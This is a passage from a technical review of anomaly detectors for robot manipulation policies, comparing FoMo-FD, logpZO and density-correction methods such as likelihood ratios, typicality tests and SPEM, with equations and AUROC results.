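A conditional score has a weakness of its own, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge. If the history is already abnormal, the next embedding can follow from it quite naturally and get a low score. The rules of probability show what is missing. For a history $h$, a later embedding $z$ and a sequence of commands $a$,

$$-\log p(h, z \mid a) = -\log p(z \mid h, a) - \log p(h \mid a).$$

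FoMo-FD's score corresponds to the first term on the right. The detector has no equivalent of the second term, which measures how unusual the history is.

The clearest case is a rollout in which objects start in an unfamiliar position. Every frame from the fixed camera is unusual, but the scene moves as expected from the commands. FoMo-FD caught 3 of 20 such rollouts, while logpZO caught 19. This is almost the reverse of the frozen-camera result, and it follows from what each density measures.

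An abnormal history can also affect the network less predictably. The model has never trained on such a history, so it has to extrapolate the distribution of the next embedding. That distribution may be wrong enough to produce a high score, which would help detection by accident, or so broad that almost no embedding would be flagged. A persistent fault also becomes part of the history within a second, so the best chance to detect it is at its onset.

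On the fixed camera, FoMo-FD caught 148 failures and logpZO caught 151, but they often caught different ones. A detector combining the two caught 205. If it sounds an alarm whenever either part does, with unchanged thresholds, then both parts caught 94 of these failures, FoMo-FD alone caught 54, and logpZO alone caught 57. On the wrist camera, FoMo-FD caught 306 failures and the combined detector caught only five more.

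A combined alarm also produces more false alarms, because either part can trigger it. If each part has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, the pair's rate is only guaranteed to be at most 10%. The same applies to an alarm that uses both cameras. A stricter threshold for each part would restore the 5% guarantee, but 19 calibration rollouts are too few to set one, so the engineers would have to collect 39 successful rollouts per task.

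With the fixed camera, the earlier version of FoMo-FD also raised false alarms on 6 of 20 successful shunt insertions, but on only 2 of the 60 successes in the other tasks. A single weak task can therefore account for most of the false alarms in an average, and the overall rate of 10% is well below the 30% rate for shunt insertions.

### Prediction error and predictive spread

The same model can produce other anomaly scores, such as prediction error, the distance between a single predicted embedding and the observed one. In the earlier version of the paper, prediction error detected at most 52.2% of failures on the wrist camera, while the noise-space score detected 96.6%.

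Part of the reason may be that several futures are often possible. Boduljak and colleagues note that a network trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the possible outcomes, and their generative forecaster had its largest advantage when it saw only a few past frames. If a needle can roll left or right, the average prediction leaves it in the middle, so both normal outcomes have a large error. Such errors in successful rollouts raise the threshold, so real failures can stay below it. FoMo-FD's model represents the whole distribution, but a score based on one predicted embedding uses little of it.

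It is less clear that better scaling explains the rest. An accurate flow divides each deviation by its expected size, so even a small deviation in a predictable direction counts heavily. But FoMo-FD solves the flow's equation with a single Runge–Kutta step. For an ideal model with Gaussian uncertainty of standard deviation $\sigma$, a deviation $\delta$ should become $\delta/\sigma$. One step gives $1.98\delta$ for $\sigma = 0.5$, close to the correct $2\delta$, but $2.79\delta$ instead of $10\delta$ for $\sigma = 0.1$. It never gives more than about $2.83\delta$. The score therefore resembles a squared prediction error in which highly predictable directions have about eight times the weight of directions with $\sigma = 1$.

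That weighting seems too mild to raise the detection rate from about one half to above 95%. Another possible cause is that computing the noise-space score feeds the observed embedding into the network, while a prediction uses only the past. If the observed embedding is unfamiliar, the network's velocities may be wrong and carry it far from the origin. In that case, some of FoMo-FD's success comes from network error on unfamiliar inputs, as it may for one-step logpZO. Running the detector again with an accurate solver would show how much.

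The other score is predictive spread, the model's uncertainty about what comes next. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it caught 13 of 320 failures (4.1%), no better than a random score at a 5% false alarm rate. But in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) got the opposite ranking on a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. Predictive spread caught 95.1% of failures there, logpZO 91.3% and prediction error 87.5%.

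Their test set had only nine failures and seven successes, so each failure counts for 11 percentage points. The three figures are averages over repeated splits of the same few recordings, and their order could easily change with more data. A technician steered the robot by remote control in all the recordings, so the failures are the technician's. Even so, a result near 95% and one near 4% can't both be typical of predictive spread.

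The two models' spreads probably measure different things. Ward and colleagues train a network to output a standard deviation for each predicted number, and it can learn to output small values on familiar inputs and larger ones elsewhere. A generative flow's uncertainty is reflected in the variety of futures it produces. That variety can be large at a normal moment, such as just before contact, and small during a failure that leaves the scene still. Neither spread uses what happened next, so a sudden slip can't affect it until the slip is part of the history.

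Ward and colleagues defend spread by arguing that a prediction can match the outcome by chance even when the input is abnormal. A chance match across a whole image embedding seems unlikely when things are moving, but it is easy when hardly anything changes. One of their recordings also shows the limits of spread. The score rose during aborted attempts to grasp a cable, which were rare in the training data but were not failures. After the robot dropped the cable and it left the picture, the score returned to normal because the empty grippers looked as they do before any grasp.

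### Demonstrations and rollouts score differently

Under FoMo-FD, successful rollouts had slightly lower and less varied peak scores than human demonstrations, probably because the policy's movements are more regular than a person's and so easier to predict. The policy has learned a kind of average of the operator's movements, without most of the hesitations and corrections.

The difference can go the other way. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), which introduced STAC, reports that calibrating on demonstrations greatly increased false alarms, so successful rollouts must have scored higher than demonstrations. The paper attributes this to the policy's compounding errors. STAC is directly sensitive to such errors because it measures whether the policy's successive plans agree. FoMo-FD instead measures whether the scene responds to the commands as expected, and it can do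 so even when the commands are slightly worse than a person's.

An engineer therefore can't assume that a threshold set from demonstrations is too high or too low without checking it for each score. FoMo-FD's real-robot tasks also had only ten held-out demonstrations, too few for a 5% guarantee even if human demonstrations and policy rollouts had scored alike.

Successful rollouts also need inspection. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* describes a robot that closes a box but damages the lids, and recommends leaving such successes out of the calibration set. FoMo-FD takes its threshold from the highest peak among 19 rollouts, so one shunt insertion that succeeded after a rough push could determine the threshold for the whole task.

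## Corrections for misplaced high density

FAIL-Detect, RC-NF and FoMo-FD raise an alarm only when the anomaly score is too high, so they treat an embedding with an unusually low score as the safest. Researchers working mostly with images have proposed many corrections for misplaced high density. The corrections address different faults, and some need examples of anomalies for tuning, which a detector built from successes doesn't have.

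### An alarm for scores that are too low

If normal data lie in the typical set, an input can be suspicious because its density is unusually high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* turns this idea into a test for a group of $M$ inputs:

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; \hat H\right|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training data. The test flags the group if $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers draw many groups of the same size from held-out normal data and take the 99th percentile of their $\hat\epsilon$ values, so the test needs no anomalies.

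With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all groups of ten such images, but only about 1% of normal groups. The test can't separate normal inputs from unfamiliar ones when both have the same likelihoods. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images almost the same distribution of likelihoods as faces, and no likelihood threshold could separate them.

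A robot detector could use the last ten frames as its group, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Averaging ten independent scores reduces the standard deviation to 32% of that of a single score, but only to 95% if each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.9. The threshold would also have to come from windows of successful rollouts, because averages of ten randomly drawn frames vary much less and would make it too tight.

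The noise-space score gives a simple version of the test for a single embedding. With an accurate flow and 274 dimensions, normal embeddings have a mean score of 274 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 274} \approx 23.4$. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the unfamiliar data have half the normal spread in every direction, their scores average 68.5, nearly nine standard deviations below the normal mean. FAIL-Detect's rule would never flag them, but a two-sided rule would flag practically all of them. A nearest-neighbour search would also miss them, because they lie about 18.5 from a typical training embedding, compared with 23.4 for new normal embeddings.

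Few robot failures will shrink the whole embedding like this. If the lower limit is three standard deviations below the mean, at about 204, roughly 70 of the 274 noise values would have to drop to zero to trigger it. The gripper stuck halfway affects only one value, so a two-sided limit would still miss it. A two-sided limit looks more promising for FoMo-FD without action input, where a frozen camera may produce abnormally short noise vectors.

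A low score is informative only if the flow transports the embedding accurately. In the one-step version of logpZO, a perfect network gives every embedding a score of zero, so whether a score fell below a lower limit would depend mostly on how well the network had learned.

Even with exact transport, the noise-space version is unreliable on images. The typicality researchers also tried flagging inputs by how far the noise vector's length was from $\sqrt d$. On the CIFAR-10 model, this flagged only 35% of groups of 25 house-number images, while the full likelihood flagged all of them. On a model trained on clothing images, it flagged no groups of digits of any size. It flagged 96% of pairs of letters, while the full likelihood flagged 8%. The researchers suggest that the volume term may carry information that the noise vector lacks, and that a trained flow doesn't necessarily produce Gaussian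 noise.

### Setting two limits from successful rollouts

A conformal version records the highest and lowest scores in each of $N$ successful rollouts. It divides the acceptable false alarm rate $\alpha$ equally between an upper and a lower score limit. The upper limit is the value at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha/2)\rceil$ among the sorted highest scores, and the lower limit is the value at position $\lfloor (N+1)\,\alpha/2\rfloor$ among the sorted lowest scores. Each limit causes false alarms in at most $\alpha/2$ of successful rollouts on average, so the total is at most $\alpha$. For a 5% target, this requires at least 39 successful rollouts, compared with 19 for a single limit.

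FAIL-Detect's time-varying band offers a cheaper solution. The engineers can keep the mean curve $\mu_t$ and spread $m(t)$ from the first group of successes but measure excursions in both directions in the second:

$$D_j = \max_t \frac{|r_{j,t}-\mu_t|}{m(t)}.$$

The alarm then sounds when a score leaves the range $\mu_t \pm h\,m(t)$, where $h$ is the conformal quantile of the $D_j$. Because the method estimates only one quantile, 19 rollouts in the second group are enough for a 5% target. However, the range extends equally far above and below the mean, while noise-space scores tend to have longer tails above it. Deviations above the mean will therefore mostly determine $h$ and make the lower limit looser than necessary.

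Either method raises the upper limit, which makes some ordinary failures harder to detect. Suppose each rollout has one Gaussian score, and a failure raises it by two standard deviations. A one-sided 5% limit detects 64% of such failures and a two-sided one 52%. If the failure raises the score by four standard deviations, the figures are 99% and 98%. The loss therefore mainly affects subtle failures, and is worth accepting only if other failures do score too low. An unequal split, such as 4% for the upper limit and 1% for the lower, reduces the loss but needs at least 99 rollouts.

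### Comparing the density with a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute misplaced density to background features that carry little information about what an input contains. When they trained PixelCNN++ on pictures of clothing, its likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels. Pictures of digits have more black background than pictures of clothing.

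Their correction trains a second model with the same architecture on corrupted training data. The corruption replaces randomly chosen pixels, usually 10% to 20% of them, and so destroys objects but leaves much of the background. The score is

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x),$$

and a low value indicates an anomaly. If both models describe the background equally well, and the background is independent of the content, its contribution cancels.

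With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, this correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 9.5% to 93.1%. With clothing as the normal data, the AUROC for digits rose from 8.9% to 99.4%. The gain was smaller for DNA from unfamiliar bacteria, where the AUROC rose from 62.6% to 75.5%. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of corruption using other anomalies, such as pictures of letters for the digit test, but they report that simulated anomalies can also be used.

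In theory, the ratio of two densities has an advantage over a single density because an invertible change of coordinates multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. If both models are accurate, the encoder's arbitrary scaling of its features therefore can't reverse the ranking.

But the ratio doesn't correct every inversion. Suppose the normal data follow a standard Gaussian and the background model learns a slightly wider one with variance $s^2 > 1$. Then

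$$\text{LLR}(x) = -\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac{1}{s^2}\right)\|x\|^2 + \text{constant},$$

which ranks inputs in exactly the same order as the original density. Embeddings with half the normal spread still look safest.

Using the method on policy embeddings requires a suitable way to corrupt them, such as replacing some of an embedding's numbers with the corresponding numbers from a randomly chosen demonstration frame. This preserves the range of each number but breaks combinations such as a closed gripper with a nut inside it. FAIL-Detect's embedding covers two nearly identical time steps, so the replacement should affect both in the same way. The background model then also learns to predict one time step from the other, and the density that comes from their similarity cancels out.

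Demonstrations of other tasks would be more convenient as background data, but they would probably work less well. The ratio would then measure whether a scene looks like the nut task, and a scene with a dropped nut still looks like that task.

Computing the ratio also requires two full log-likelihoods. In the earlier example, estimating the volume term from one random vector gave an error of about 92 nats. The difference between two such estimates would have an error of about 130 nats if they are independent. The method is therefore practical for the 274-number embedding, where an exact calculation is feasible, but hardly for one with 6,732 numbers.

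### A ratio without a flow

Pretrained features allow a version that needs no neural density model. Ahmadian, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Novelty Detection in Pretrained Representation Space with Locally Adapted Likelihood Ratio*, first find the training vector $\hat z$ closest to the test vector $z$. They then take the nearest neighbours of $\hat z$, for example ten, and use them to estimate a separate variance $\hat\Sigma$ for each feature. The score compares this local Gaussian with a single Gaussian fitted to all the training vectors:

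$$s(z) = \log N(z;\mu,\Sigma) - \log N(z;\hat z,\hat\Sigma).$$

A higher score means a more anomalous vector. The local variances help because distance alone ignores direction. If normal vectors lie along a curve, a point slightly further along the curve should score lower than a point equally far from $\hat z$ but off to one side.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the score on 768-dimensional features from DINO and iBOT, two image encoders trained without labels. The normal and novel images were closely related, such as known and unknown bird species. Their method did considerably better than nearest-neighbour distance and mostly beat the other methods they compared.

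Correcting density with local variances suits policy embeddings because it requires only normal data and no training. But at ten frames per second, the ten nearest neighbours of a demonstration frame could all come from the same second of the same demonstration. The local variances would then describe the movement in one recording, and a successful rollout that took a slightly different path could look highly abnormal. Allowing at most one neighbour from each demonstration should help, if there are enough demonstrations.

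### Compression and disagreement between models

Image flows favour smooth pictures, so Serrà and colleagues penalise pictures that are easy to compress. In the version that Kim and Yoon tested, the anomaly score is

$$S(x) = -\log p(x) - L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the length of the image after PNG compression. A plain picture has a small $L$, so less is subtracted and the score stays higher. This is a likelihood ratio in disguise, because any compression scheme implies a probability of about $2^{-L}$ for a file that it compresses to $L$ bits.

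The penalty requires no examples of anomalies, but it has no obvious equivalent for policy embeddings. General-purpose compressors work poorly on lists of decimal numbers because the last digits look random. The camera image could be compressed instead, but its complexity is a poor correction for a density computed on the embedding rather than the image, especially when part of the embedding comes from joint and gripper readings.

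Choi and colleagues instead train several models independently and penalise disagreement. Their score is the average log-likelihood minus its variance across models,

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \text{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

and low values count as anomalous. The idea targets estimation error, since models that agree on familiar inputs may assign very different densities elsewhere. It can't help if the true density is itself misleading, because perfect models would all agree.

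Other researchers had little success with this method. Ren and colleagues found that an ensemble of five models raised the AUROC for digits from 8.9% to only 22.1%. The typicality researchers trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 and found that house numbers still scored at least as normal as the photographs. An ensemble of flows on policy embeddings would be easy to train from successes alone, but the balance between the average and the variance is arbitrary. Changing from nats to bits multiplies the average by 1.44 and the variance by 2.08, which can alter the ranking.

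### Density and intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues base a correction on their geometric explanation, accepting an input only if both its log-likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high enough. They estimate the dimension by taking the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to data and counting the singular values above a cutoff, which they choose using only training data. A singular value measures how strongly the map stretches one direction, so a small one indicates a direction in which the modelled data hardly vary.

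With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 6.3% to 93.6% for house numbers, but only from 39.1% to 65.5% for celebrity faces. It did no harm on pairs where likelihood already worked. For example, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 stayed at 98.7% with house numbers as the normal data.

These figures are optimistic, though, because the calculation uses the pair of thresholds with the highest detection rate at each false alarm rate, and finding that pair requires anomalies. The result also can't fall below that of likelihood alone, since the dimension threshold can be set so low that it never rejects anything. In a robot detector, both thresholds would have to be set from successes, for example by dividing the false alarm rate between them.

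The method is feasible for the nut task, where computing the derivatives takes about as much computation as an exact volume term. It would be slow for embeddings with thousands of dimensions. It also wouldn't detect the shrunken Gaussian, because the perfect flow there is the identity map, whose singular values all equal one everywhere.

### Scoring several statistics together

A detector can learn which combinations of statistics are normal instead of choosing between the noise-space score and the full likelihood. According to Kamkari and colleagues, Morningstar and colleagues train an additional model on summary statistics of the data. Osada and colleagues fit a mixture of three Gaussians to two numbers per image: the log-density of its noise vector and its compressed length.

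For policy embeddings, the volume term could replace the compressed length. If $a(x)$ is the noise-space score, $v(x)$ the volume term and $q$ a density fitted to these pairs from successful rollouts, the anomaly score is

$$S(x) = -\log q\big(a(x), v(x)\big).$$

This would detect the anomaly in both of the one-dimensional examples that compared lopO with logpZO earlier. The stuck gripper has a normal noise-space score of zero, but its volume term is −47.7, compared with about 1.8 for a fully open or closed gripper. The input at $x = 4$, in the falsely dense band, has a high noise-space score of 10.7. Its volume term is also high, at about 7.7 compared with about zero for ordinary inputs. These two effects partly cancel when the terms are summed.

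The pair produces a single anomaly score, so it needs only one conformal limit, but fitting $q$ takes extra successful rollouts. It also brings back the computationally demanding volume term. An estimation error of 92 nats would make the stuck gripper undetectable.

### The corrections on the same two flows

Kim and Yoon tested several of these corrections on ResFlow, a flow built from residual networks, and on Glow. They scored one image at a time. Each cell shows the AUROC in percent for ResFlow, then Glow. The column headings list the normal data first.

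| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Clothing, digits | Digits, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6 / 8.1 | 99.7 / 99.2 | 88.0 / 73.6 | 97.9 / 100.0 |
| Two-sided, noise length | 93.4 / 65.4 | 99.0 / 97.8 | 20.7 / 26.3 | 0.6 / 90.4 |
| Two-sided, likelihood | 88.7 / 49.3 | 99.4 / 98.9 | 77.0 / 58.8 | 96.9 / 100.0 |
| Likelihood ratio | 85.1 / 84.8 | 96.4 / 10.8 | 97.2 / 96.2 | 8.7 / 98.8 |
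| Compression penalty | 79.4 / 87.2 | 99.1 / 52.7 | 88.1 / 86.0 | 34.1 / 97.1 |
| Gaussian mixture | 89.2 / 87.4 | 99.3 / 97.6 | 84.9 / 79.6 | 99.2 / 100.0 |

Most of the corrections greatly improve detection in the best-known failure case but fail badly in another. The likelihood ratio reduced the AUROC of a nearly perfect Glow detector for CIFAR-10 images to 10.8%. Kamkari and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different flow, where the ratio lowered the AUROC on that pair of datasets from 98.7% to 30.2% and the compression penalty lowered it to 77.1%. They suggest that these methods overfit to the well-known failures, which earlier comparisons focused on.

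This is a serious problem for robot detectors because an engineer with only successful rollouts can't know whether future failures will have unusually high or low density. A correction that reverses the ordinary cases, where failures have low density, could therefore make the detector worse. The Gaussian mixture is the safest method in the table, but it isn't reliable everywhere. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and celebrity faces as the anomalies, it reached only 40.5% on ResFlow, compared with 63.5% for likelihood alone.

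### How much the flow contributes to SPEM

Kim and Yoon propose a correction of their own, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM). Noise raises entropy and lowers a flow's likelihood, so SPEM adds more noise to images that look less familiar. A pretrained classifier, ResNet-152, turns each training image into a feature vector and stores it in a memory bank. For a new image, $\lambda$ is the highest cosine similarity between its features and any stored vector. SPEM then computes the flow's log-likelihood for

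$$x' = x + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N\big(0,\ ((1-\lambda)\,\alpha)^2 I\big),$$

where $\alpha$ here sets the overall noise strength.

On ResFlow, SPEM raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 2.6% to 99.2% when CIFAR-10 was the normal data, and it reached at least 92% on all ten pairs of datasets. But a variant that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise reached 99.4%. In this variant, the image affects the result only through $\lambda$, so the flow's output is a complicated and slightly random function of the similarity.

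Using $\lambda$ directly as the score gave 99.5%. It matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs and was 0.03 points behind on the tenth. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this and don't claim SPEM outperforms similarity alone. They present the noise-only result as evidence that entropy determines flow likelihood more than content does. That seems right, but it also means that SPEM's high AUROC is weak evidence that the flow can recognise unfamiliar images.

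They also tested SPEM with deliberately uninformative similarity, replacing the real $\lambda$ values with random ones that separated normal images from anomalies with an AUROC of only about 76%. SPEM reached between 78% and 82%, so the flow added some information. However, all three tests used house numbers as the normal data, where the plain likelihood scores above 99%, so the noise had removed most of the flow's useful information. A test on one of the inverted pairs would have been more informative.

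Results on corrupted digits look similar. Across 15 kinds of corruption, SPEM beat similarity by at most 0.9 points, and it trailed by as much as 2.0 points when the digits changed size.

On a robot, SPEM would need only data from successful runs, with the policy embeddings as the memory bank. But adding equal noise in every direction would distort the scores. The earlier example has 200 directions with a standard deviation of 0.01. With the paper's $\alpha$ of 0.4, an embedding with a similarity of 0.98 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.008, which adds about 128 to its noise-space score. At a similarity of 0.97, the noise adds 288. This 0.01 change in similarity moves the score by nearly seven standard deviations and hides whatever the flow had measured. Engineers should at least test the similarity by itself before adding a flow to it.

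### Changing the flow

Engineers could narrow the coupling networks, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for images, without needing examples of failures. The width is hard to choose, because a network that is too narrow will miss relations that matter, such as the one between the gripper and the nut. A simpler way to remove the link between FAIL-Detect's two time steps is to give the flow only the latest one. This loses information about movement, but two nearly simultaneous frames contain little of it.

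Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021), in *InFlow*, add what they call an attention mechanism. It isn't attention in the usual sense of a network weighting parts of its input, but a switch $c(x)$ that equals 1 for familiar inputs and 0 for others. Each coupling layer becomes

$$y_2 = x_2 \odot \exp\big(c(x)\,a(x_1)\big) + c(x)\,b(x_1),$$

where $x_1$ is the half that the layer copies and $x_2$ the half that it changes. If $c(x) = 0$, every layer leaves its input unchanged. The flow then returns the density of the raw input under a standard Gaussian, with no volume term to raise it.

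A separate statistical test controls the switch $c$. It uses maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two samples, to compare encoded test inputs with encoded normal images, and sets $c$ to zero if the difference is significant. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, InFlow had an AUROC of 100% for house numbers and celebrity faces but 55.6% for Tiny ImageNet. Kumar and colleagues attribute the weak result to overlapping object classes and detail lost in shrinking the images.

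As with SPEM, detection depends mostly on another detector that runs before the flow. The discrepancy formula also needs at least two test inputs, while the methods in the comparison score single images, so the perfect results may partly reflect evidence from several images at once. The test would tend to reject successful runs if applied to consecutive robot frames, because ten nearly identical frames look very different from ten frames drawn from the whole task.

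### Changing the embedding

Ding and colleagues compared encoders and found that the choice of features can matter as much as any correction to the score. A robot's policy comes with its own encoder, but engineers can still rescale or compress the encoder's output.

Dividing each embedding coordinate by its standard deviation across the demonstrations doesn't change how an exact density ranks embeddings, because it multiplies the density by the same constant everywhere. But it can greatly improve the computed score. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 0.01, an anomaly five standard deviations from the mean ended up at only 0.45 after ten Euler steps, instead of at 5. After rescaling, ten steps with the ideal velocity carry it to about 4.4.

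Rescaling each number in the embedding separately won't widen narrow directions that combine several correlated numbers. For those, the engineers need to rescale using the full covariance matrix. If the demonstrations vary little, both methods also magnify tiny differences, such as those caused by a slightly moved camera. Adding a small constant to each variance before dividing limits this.

Cook and colleagues' reason for dividing classifier features by their length doesn't apply to a policy embedding, where joint readings contribute to the length.

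Compressing to fewer dimensions makes a small change easier to detect if the compression preserves that change. In the earlier calculation, shifting one noise value by five standard deviations gave an AUROC of about 77% with 274 dimensions, and it would give about 95% with 30. If the compression discards the affected direction, the AUROC falls to 50%. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which normal data vary most, and these may describe the arm's movement better than the position of a small nut. The discarded part is therefore worth checking separately, for instance with the Residual score that Ding and colleagues tested on image features.

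### What the robot experiments tested

The results for the corrections above come from images and, in one case, DNA, but the robot papers tested a few related ideas. The difference between success and failure scores in *SAFE* resembles a likelihood ratio, but computing it requires examples of failure. FoMo-FD's combination with logpZO is closer to the methods that use several statistics. It needs only examples of success, and it improved detection mainly on the fixed camera. logpZO had a lower detection rate on FoMo-FD's compressed features than on the policy's visual tokens. This is a reason for caution about dimension reduction, though the two sets of features differed in more than size.

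A two-sided limit would be the easiest correction to test on existing robot data, because it requires no new model. Xu and colleagues had thousands of simulated rollouts per policy. If they stored the logpZO scores, they could calculate what fraction of missed failures scored lower, at some point, than nearly all successful rollouts at the same stage. A large fraction would justify the higher upper limit, while a fraction near the false alarm rate would mean that adding the lower limit only reduces detections.
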